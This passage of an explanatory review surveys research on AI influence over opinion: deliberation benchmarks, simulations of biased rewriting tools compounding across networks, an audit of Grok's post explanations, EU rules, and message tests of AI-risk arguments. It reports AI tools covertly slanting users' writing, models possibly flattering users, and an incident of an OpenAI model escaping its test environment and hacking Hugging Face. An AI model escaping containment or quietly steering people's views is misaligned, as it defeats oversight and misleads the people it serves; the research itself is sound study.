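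The experiments so far count any move towards the model's side as persuasion, whether people learned something or just gave in. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes distinguishing good influence from bad by comparing a model's influence with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. People who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

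The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained more support on average in the original polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. This correlation held for both the chatbot proposals (p = .01) and the others (p = .02), but there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although people rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less convincing than most of the others.

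Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable. A similar outcome isn't enough to show that, because deliberation is valued for how people reach their conclusions. Suppose citizens in a poll warmed to a proposal after learning that it was cheap. A model that told everyone it was free would move opinion in the same direction and score well. So would one that moved people twice as far as the evidence justified, since a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the shifts. The researchers acknowledge that models may change opinions by quite different means. The polls were also over before these models came out, so the outcomes may match because the models learned from reports of the results or from the same expert advice that went into the briefings.

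It is also uncertain whether deliberation works mainly through reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites the political scientist Michael Neblo's argument that the case for deliberation depends on it doing so, along with mixed evidence. In one study, statements backed by reasons changed more opinions. In another, with 65 people in eight groups, sharing personal experiences had a significant effect. A personal experience can be a good reason, but it can also carry more weight than it should. Someone also has to choose the briefing material, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, and no choice is completely neutral.

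In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it didn't change after the conversations with models. This suggests that the conversations lacked something. The researchers say models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. It may also matter that citizens in a deliberative poll hear the other side's arguments from people who believe them, which can't happen in a chat with a model.

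Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to do well on the benchmark. The danger would be easy to overlook in rewriting tools. Training a tool to move readers as deliberation does would reward it for strengthening drafts on the side that usually gains support and weakening drafts on the other, regardless of how good their arguments were.

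## Simulations and audits: small edits across a whole public debate

The persuasion experiments measured readers one at a time. On a social network, a reader who changes their mind also writes posts, and if the same tool rewrites those posts, it can slant them too. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of small edits compound this way on a real platform. The argument that they do rests mainly on a mathematical model.

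### An opinion model with an editor in the middle

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone in it holds an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and updates it in steps:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts

The number λ measures how stubborn a person is, from near 0 for someone who follows their neighbours to near 1 for someone who hardly moves from their starting opinion. The average can give some neighbours more weight than others.

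In the original model, people's posts say exactly what they think. Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI tool, so that a person with opinion x publishes a post that expresses

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the opinion the tool pulls every post towards, and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's own opinion that remains in the post. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a writer with opinion 0.4 publishes a post at 0.46, and a writer with opinion 0.9 publishes one at 0.86. The researchers compare the tool to an invisible neighbour who always holds opinion ν and influences everybody.

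Suppose everyone uses this tool, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, and the average opinion starts at 0.4. The one-off bias, meaning the average change the tool makes to people's starting opinions, is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06. After one step, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.442, a smaller rise than the edit because people are partly stubborn. Their next posts start from 0.442, the tool raises those to about 0.494, and the average opinion rises to 0.466. Each further step adds 56% as much as the one before, and the average settles at about 0.495, a total shift of about 0.095, or 1.59 times the one-off bias.

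The general formula for this amplification factor is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

It holds if everyone is equally stubborn, the tool edits everyone's posts, and each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, as when friends influence each other equally. The factor is above 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people are stubborn enough that λ is 0.5 or more, the network always shrinks the bias. For example, the factor is 0.83 when λ = 0.5 and m = 0.8.

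Under these conditions, the final average opinion is a weighted average of the starting average, with weight λ, and the tool's point ν, with weight (1 − λ)(1 − m). In the example the weights are 0.3 and 0.14, so ν gets about a third of the total weight, although the tool replaces only a fifth of each opinion. The formula also implies that the factor is largest when the edits are weakest. With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.99, the factor is above 8, but the one-off bias is only 0.003 and the final shift only 0.025.

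### Simulations on real networks

To relax some of these conditions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the process on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with a curve estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits of real posts, which they scored for stance before and after editing. In the main comparisons, 60% of users ran every post through Gemma and the rest never did. The researchers let stubbornness vary between users and ran each simulation 20 times, with 100 steps per run.

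In one set of simulations, the average user started out against abortion. Without the tool, average opinion stayed against it, but the more people used the tool, the more favourable average opinion became. Across topics, the more Gemma's edits leaned in one direction, the further that way average opinion generally ended up. The shift was largest when users were easily influenced, and when the tool favoured the slightly smaller of two nearly equal sides. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

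In the latest version of the paper, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Press reports of 9.2 times are based on an earlier version. Both figures come from the most extreme combination of settings, and such a ratio can be large just because the one-off bias is small.

These simulations use real follower links and Gemma's actual edits, but the opinions and stubbornness are assumed. The researchers assigned starting opinions at random, whereas people on Twitter tend to follow others who agree with them. Experiments with people support the general form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but they don't show that λ is 0.3 for abortion. In Huq and colleagues' group chats on political topics, only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position during four rounds of discussion. But each round lasted three minutes, and a step in the opinion model could represent a day or a year.

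The result depends mainly on the tool pushing in the same direction every time and on people continuing to use it. If they stopped, the average in the worked example would drift back to 0.4, because everyone stays anchored to their starting opinion. The simulations also treat the software's stance score as the opinion that readers take from a post. If part of the measured bias is only cheerfulness, readers may discount it. The formula also doesn't cover edits that make supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, although Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions do make writers seem more extreme.

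One omission has the opposite effect. Writers in the model keep their own opinions when they publish a tilted post, but in experiments, people who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their opinions towards the assistant's side.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

A platform can determine which way its AI tool sways readers, perhaps unintentionally. On X, the feature "Explain this post" has the chatbot Grok add background to a post. The original stays visible and isn't rewritten, but the background can change what readers take from it. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature by giving its publicly released instructions to Grok 4.1 Fast.

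The researchers used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok answered each post five times, giving three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then judged which side each claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the difference in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

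The posts themselves could explain that difference, for instance if the pro-life ones made claims that were easier to back up. So the researchers used the same posts and removed the four guidelines in Grok's instructions one at a time. The guideline asking for truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives" widened the difference in support by 20 points, and without it the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from zero. No other guideline had a comparable effect on the bias, though asking for scientific studies produced fewer neutral claims.

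The instruction was to challenge such narratives "if necessary", according to the researchers' own summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). The instruction doesn't mention abortion, and a reader could easily take it for a neutral call for independent thinking. Presumably Grok treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream one.

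The audit covers only one topic and uses posts from 2016. But because it tests one guideline at a time, it is better evidence about causes than most of the work on biased edits. It also complicates the simulations, because Gemma's edits favoured abortion while Grok's explanations favoured opponents of abortion, so the effects might partly cancel out if the public used both.

### What EU law requires

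Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law would probably allow all of this. They describe the EU's AI Act as not yet in force, but the law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. However, another law firm, COBALT, says the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

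The table lists the rules that come closest to covering a rewriting tool. The last column is based on the researchers' reading, with the effect of the amendment added.

| Rule | What it requires | Why it may not cover a tilted rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document their tests and tell other developers about the models' limitations. | It is unclear whether they have to test for a tendency to shift opinions. |
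| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks. | The risks named include illegal, false or discriminatory content. A slanted post is usually none of these. |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence elections or votes face strict duties. | The tools are intended to help people write. The amendment has also postponed these duties. |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Whoever uses AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say so. | There is an exemption if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. |
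| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess risks to civic discourse, elections and free expression. | Nobody has shown that tilted rewrites cause such harm. |

The reading of Article 55 is debatable, because a recital to the Act also mentions "harmful bias" and threats to democratic values. The Digital Services Act seems the best fit, since its wording plainly covers harm to public debate and only the evidence is missing.

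The 2026 changes affect supervision more than the substance of the rules. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also has authority over AI systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions. The office has had full powers to investigate since August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. A&O Shearman (2026) notes that a new Article 4a provides a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. This might help developers test a tool on real posts about religion or politics.

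None of this obliges a platform to keep a user's meaning, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds after the amendment. The Act does touch on the issue in Article 50(2), which requires developers to make their systems mark AI-generated text as such. Tools that only do standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning, are exempt. Whether a feature that improves users' posts has to mark its output may therefore depend on how closely its rewrites keep the original meaning.

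### The same few arguments

The range of arguments in a debate can also narrow while average opinion stays the same. The opinion model can't show this because it represents each person's opinion as a number and leaves out their reasons. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments that people and AI models made on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. AI models from five companies wrote 23,381 essays.

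Another model extracted each essay's main argument and marked which ones substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group (human or AI) made much the same argument in that debate. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments for keeping the habits that prevent disease but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences, and the futility of trying to control everything in suburban life.

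The gap probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary people. The main comparison used one representative argument per model, which leaves out each model's less typical answers. Editors had also invited the human writers, presumably wanting some variety, and a random sample of people posting online would repeat one another more.

When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, the share of unique arguments in the New York Times debates rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini), but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

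These models wrote from scratch, so the study doesn't show what happens to a finished draft. In the test closest to rewriting, the models received a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective. Even when a model wrote for different people, only 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% for human writers who shared a main argument. This part of the study covers just 16 debates, but it suggests that people who bring their own conclusion to a model may still come away with the same reasons as everyone else. The model has less room to supply those reasons when a draft already contains some, but it has plenty when a user asks for a steelman.

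The models' supporting points also tended to be more general. For example, a human writer cited the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, whereas Claude wrote that "research indicates" something about sex offenders. Training may reinforce these tendencies. All six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tried, including reward models trained on human preferences, tended to score essays higher when their arguments were common rather than unique, although one of the comparisons could be due to chance.

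### Peer reviews written by AI

Scientific peer review gives some idea of how model-written judgements accumulate in an institution. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detection software used. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. When run on the conference's 2022 reviews, it classified no fully human review as fully AI-generated.

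Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind. They say in their abstract that the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports nearly the same averages from Pangram's analysis, so the smaller figure is almost certainly right. If AI caused the whole gap, it would have raised the average score at the conference by about 0.06 points. A paper with one AI review out of four would have gained about 0.08 points, which could matter only for borderline papers.

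The reviews also differed in what they commented on, according to labels assigned by GPT-4o. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. If authors learn to write for such reviewers, these differences in focus could change research more than a third of a point does.

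Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, their scores would have matched those of other reviewers, so they must have let the AI judge the paper as well. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI may also be busier, less expert or more generous. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for what it writes, so some may have checked the text and agreed with it.

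### When AI suggestions kept opponents talking

Huq and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI in the middle of a conversation can help a network. They registered their plans in advance, then ran 80 online sessions with 711 Americans. In each session, 6 to 15 people discussed the political topic that divided them most evenly. They talked in groups of three or four, and after each of the four rounds they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

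The researchers randomly assigned most sessions to one of three conditions. In the first, participants had no help. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own position, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the third, its suggestions also took account of the other members' positions, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

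The study measured segregation as the correlation between group members' positions, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people sort themselves by opinion. With the cooperative suggestions, the correlation fell by 0.135 over the session, a significantly steeper decline than without help. The one-sided suggestions had no significant effect on the correlation, but they moved the groups' average positions further apart. In sessions added later, participants saw only a written reminder to be cooperative. Their messages became slightly more positive, but segregation didn't fall.

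This doesn't contradict Tsirtsis and colleagues, because it concerns who talks to whom, not what they end up believing. In the simple version of the opinion model, the amplification factor doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, so a tool could mix people together and still shift the average opinion. The experiment does challenge the idea that AI mediation must make public debate worse. Both kinds of suggestion came from the same model, and the instructions made the difference, as they did with Grok.

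It is less clear that the messages preserved the participants' arguments. GPT-4o based its suggestions on a position on a seven-point scale, not on a draft, and people sent 96% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. One cooperative suggestion on immigration starts with the claim that children's safety is key, then adds that migrants can enrich the community. A person who favours immigration might never have raised children's safety. The researchers measured whether messages were positive, polite or toxic, but not whether they matched what the senders would have said. Some groups may have stayed mixed partly because their members read milder versions of one another's views.

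### How to detect real amplification

Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. To show amplification, the study would have to find that average opinion in a community moves further than the tool moves the average post. A platform could randomly assign some communities a rewriting tool and others a plain spelling corrector. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individuals, because people with the tool would influence friends without it. Researchers would also need to survey opinions privately, because people's posts would reflect the tool's edits as well as their views. To compare the two shifts, they would need readers to rate drafts and rewrites on the same scale as the survey.

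The most informative group would be people who never use the tool but follow others who do. If their opinions moved towards feminism and away from atheism, in line with the tool's measured biases, and did not change on topics where it had none, outside events would be an unlikely explanation.

A short study could easily miss the effect. In the worked example, opinion shifts by 0.042 in the first step, less than the one-off bias of 0.06, and the shift exceeds the bias only later. The opinion model also predicts that opinions will drift back after the tool is removed. LinkedIn's withdrawal of its post-improving feature might have allowed a rough test of this prediction if anyone had surveyed its users before and after, although most people who argue about atheism do so elsewhere.

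The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for this access. Researchers who can't get a platform's cooperation could adapt Huq and colleagues' chat rooms, replacing the suggestions with a polishing tool whose bias is known and bringing the same people back for several weeks.

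## Surveys and message tests: which AI-risk arguments move people

Campaign groups, think tanks and communications firms test arguments about AI on samples of the public before spending money on promoting them. Much of this testing concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Some testers want the public to worry about this and others want it to welcome AI, but both generally write several messages, see which scores best and recommend it. Anyone can then ask a model to rewrite a draft to follow the recommendation.

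Some recommendations from message tests only require the model to reword a claim. Others require a different claim that supports the same policy, as when someone who wants AI safety tests because they fear extinction argues that the tests would protect jobs. A recommendation can also lead the model to argue for a different policy. Testers tend to call all of these changes "framing", which hides how much the author's argument has changed.

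*The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you*, an anonymous website for people who campaign on AI policy, gives an example of a rewrite that changes the policy an argument calls for. The original sample text objects that AI companies have spent $175 million on super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and calls for a ban on such spending. After several rounds of revision with simulated audiences, the text calls for AI testing standards instead. According to the site, the revisions changed only the framing and kept the core facts. But the original author wanted to stop companies from buying influence, and the new policy would leave that spending legal. The site justifies the change by claiming that the word "ban" lowers support by 9 to 20 points, but it doesn't name the research behind the figure.

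### When only the words change

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of rewording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version that described the systems in human terms. It said, for example, that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other version said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI on subjects such as job losses, safety testing and loss of human control.

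The choice of version made little or no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes, and the evidence on the other was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their fear of losing control to AI did not clearly change.

Hou and colleagues suggest that substance matters more than style, which is plausible but goes a little beyond what their experiment tested. The alarming articles differed from the others in subject, tone and stance, and the researchers compared the people who read them only with those people's own earlier answers. They also tested only one kind of rewording, and removing "probably" might well have more effect than removing "think".

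### Arguments that AI could end in catastrophe

Arguments for existential risk seem to move people, but only slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

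The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate problems.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young got mixed results in 2024 from four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven AI-risk arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. When the pollsters listed counterarguments below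 each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

People gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates of the risk.

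A longer presentation may do more, at least for people who choose to attend one. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

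The evaluation had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers out of courtesy to the speaker. Soares, a co-author of the evaluation, is also a committed advocate who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The finding about newcomers is also uncertain because the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might have decided they had known very little.

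The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so the final median of about 70% is an estimate of the risk if that happens. A rewrite that said "the audience put the risk at 70%" would drop that condition and make the claim broader.

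In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a much larger effect from about three minutes of reading. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement to slow AI development, gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one each of four short texts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less concerned. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand, so people had to judge whether it had changed. They also had three ways to answer "more" and only one to answer "less".

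In a pilot of four texts, a story about gradually losing control of AI did best, followed by a text on experts' worries. Readers spent over four minutes on the survey with the story and under two on the one with the experts' views. The differences between the texts could easily be chance, so the pilot gives little reason to prefer the story.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk to the public about something other than AI risk. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans, although it was rising faster than any other. Linking AI to things people already worry about is an obvious response.

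In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience.

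An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last.

This method ranks messages well but can't show that any of them works. People have to pick a best and a worst message even if all four would move them, or none would. There was no control group that read no messages, so a message that ranked last could still have the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. Each theme's score is also based on only three sentences.

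The results don't fully support the recommendations either. The abstract says that existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did poorly too, partly because of one message about an AI therapist. The other two mental health messages averaged zero, meaning that people chose them as best about as often as worst. Messages about jobs did best, but people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected worries about their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

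Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to catastrophic risks and ends with specific regulations. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they are reacting. Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, in July and August 2026.

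In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these citations with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect", because people who had dismissed the danger as science fiction now had a real case to consider.

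That seems likely, but the firm doesn't say how many people took part, how large the effect was or who paid for the tests. It had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. In the first round, people had supported the six regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have made the danger more believable without winning many new supporters for the regulations.

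### Messages in favour of AI

The industry's side also runs campaigns. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliated nonprofit are promoting AI's economic benefits to American voters. That may not be the most persuasive argument, at least in Britain.

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, describes one of the better-designed tests. Teneo randomly assigned 2,004 British adults to read one of five messages in favour of AI or no message, then asked whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

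| Message | Support for increasing use of AI |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| AI can be developed and used safely and responsibly | 45% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will revolutionise our public services | 56% |

People who liked the message about public services mostly mentioned the National Health Service (NHS), especially shorter waiting times. Teneo concludes that only this argument changed minds, because only its effect was statistically significant. But its effect was just 4 points larger than that of the message about everyday life, a gap that could easily be chance with about 330 people per group. The gain of 11 points over no message is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19.

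The reassuring message was that clear rules, testing and human oversight can manage the risks. Although 63% of its readers found it believable, support among them was no higher than among people who had read nothing. Perhaps readers already believed the message, or perhaps its opening line about people's concerns reminded them of the risks.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, measured agreement rather than persuasion. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, showing them quotations without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation and 31% disagreed.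 But few people would object to moral discernment, and a statement that readers already accept can't change their minds much.

### Which recommendations change the argument?

The table sorts the main recommendations by what a rewriter would have to change in a draft. The first recommendation comes from critics of humanlike language, whose assumptions Hou and colleagues tested.

| Recommended change | What changes | Reason |
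| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe AI in plain terms instead of human ones | The words | The rest of the claim stays the same, unless the author really meant that AI thinks. |
| Tell a story about losing control instead of citing experts (Wilson) | The claim | A possible course of events replaces the testimony of experts. |
| Cite the Hugging Face incident instead of executives' warnings (Engagious) | The claim | The new premise is about what a model did, not what executives fear. |
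| Talk about jobs and children instead of extinction (Trippenbach and colleagues) | The claim | The harm is different, though both arguments can support regulation. |
| Promise a better NHS instead of economic growth (Teneo) | The claim | The benefit is different, though both arguments support more use of AI. |
| Call for specific rules instead of "more regulation" (Engagious) | The policy | The author now supports particular rules, including more local say over data centres. |
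| Call for careful stewardship instead of praising AI's spread (Toscano and Stone) | The policy | An argument for building AI faster becomes one for restraint. |
| Call for "standards" instead of a "ban" (the anonymous website) | The policy | The new rules cover AI systems, not political spending. |

Only the first recommendation is mainly a matter of wording, and it is the one with the best evidence that it makes little difference.

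The jobs and children row is the hardest to classify, because "regulation" can mean almost anything. Worry about jobs supports retraining or a tax on automation, and worry about children supports age limits for chatbots. A government could do all of this without making extinction any less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues are counting on public pressure over everyday harms to produce laws against the larger harms too. They may be right, but their survey tested which messages people preferred and did not test what kind of law they would want.

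A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly start with jobs, but a model that rewrites someone else's draft to start with jobs is attributing a concern to the writer that they may not share.

### What the best score selects for

Choosing the highest-scoring of many messages favours everything that raises the score, whether or not the tester cares about it. Suppose a message's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the quality of its reasons, how alarming it is, and luck. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much messages differ, is 1 point for reasons and 2 points each for alarm and luck, then the total score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 points.

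If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 18 messages will on average beat the mean by 1.82 standard deviations, or about 5.5 points. Reasons, alarm and luck each contribute to that lead in proportion to the square of their standard deviations, so better reasons account for only a ninth of it, about 0.6 points, while alarm and luck account for about 2.4 points each. If a model wrote 500 versions instead, the best would beat the mean by about 9 points, and better reasons would still account for only a ninth of that. Testing the winning message again on new people would show how much of its lead came from luck, but not how much came from alarm.

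A false claim can win a message test in the same way. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans about AI and found that 57% thought it was advancing too fast. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the pro-technology think tank ITIF, criticises the firm's report for also testing a political advertisement which said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says that no credible research supports that figure, and that the firm scored the advertisement by how far it moved voters towards Democratic candidates. Under that method, a false claim would score lower for being false only if voters noticed.

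Asking people which message they like best doesn't reliably show which one will change their views. Readers found the dummy argument about music compelling and Teneo's reassurance believable, but neither changed their views much. The same may be true of experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts generally liked the safety texts they read, but their concern rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

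*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. In two experiments, people wrote a story about their own lives with an AI model that set the scene and suggested what came next. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used a story about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The other, with 894 people, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites.

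Compared with writing about something unrelated, the stories made both risks feel closer, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. But support for the related policies rose by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.10 for science funding, which may be due to chance. Measuring only closeness would have made the two stories look equally successful. The researchers changed their attitude questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference in policy support.

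Neither story was about AI risk, but the method is relevant to the advice to avoid talking about extinction because people can't relate to it. A model could keep the subject and make it personal by writing about an AI catastrophe in the reader's own town. But the details would be invented, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely without giving any reason to think it is.

### Adding a comprehension question or a counterargument

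A comprehension question can show whether people were persuaded by the argument the author meant to make. Hou and colleagues gave readers a nine-question test and dropped the 85 of 900 who got fewer than seven right. A message test could instead ask readers which policy the message was meant to support. For example, someone who reads about job losses might say they would sign a petition for AI regulation and explain that the law would stop companies from replacing workers. If the petition is for a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, the tester would count them as supporting that law when they had a different one in mind.

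Reporting results both for everyone and for those who understood would be better than dropping those who didn't. Hou and colleagues excluded 38 of the 200 readers of the plain articles on language models and 25 of the 200 readers of the humanlike ones. The difference may be due to chance, but exclusions like these can make the groups no longer comparable.

A strong counterargument would change which messages are most persuasive. The claim about 75% of jobs would probably persuade few people if they then read that no credible forecast comes close. The Hugging Face incident should remain more persuasive because it happened, although a critic could still deny that it makes extinction likely. The ranking of Teneo's messages might also change if people read that AI had failed to shorten waiting lists somewhere.

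The reply must be strong, so opponents of the message should write it. Engagious also tested a script by imagined techno-optimists, but said most of its arguments were weak. In Grace and Young's polls, short counterarguments were enough to reverse the average effect. At Harvard, estimates rose despite Kestin's objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

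## Rewriting in the public debate about AI risk

Careful statements about AI risk often contain a reassuring part and a worrying part. A rewriter can change which side the statement seems to take by trimming or softening only one part, sometimes without writing anything false. Two statements from late 2026 show how this could happen.

### Low risk, with reservations

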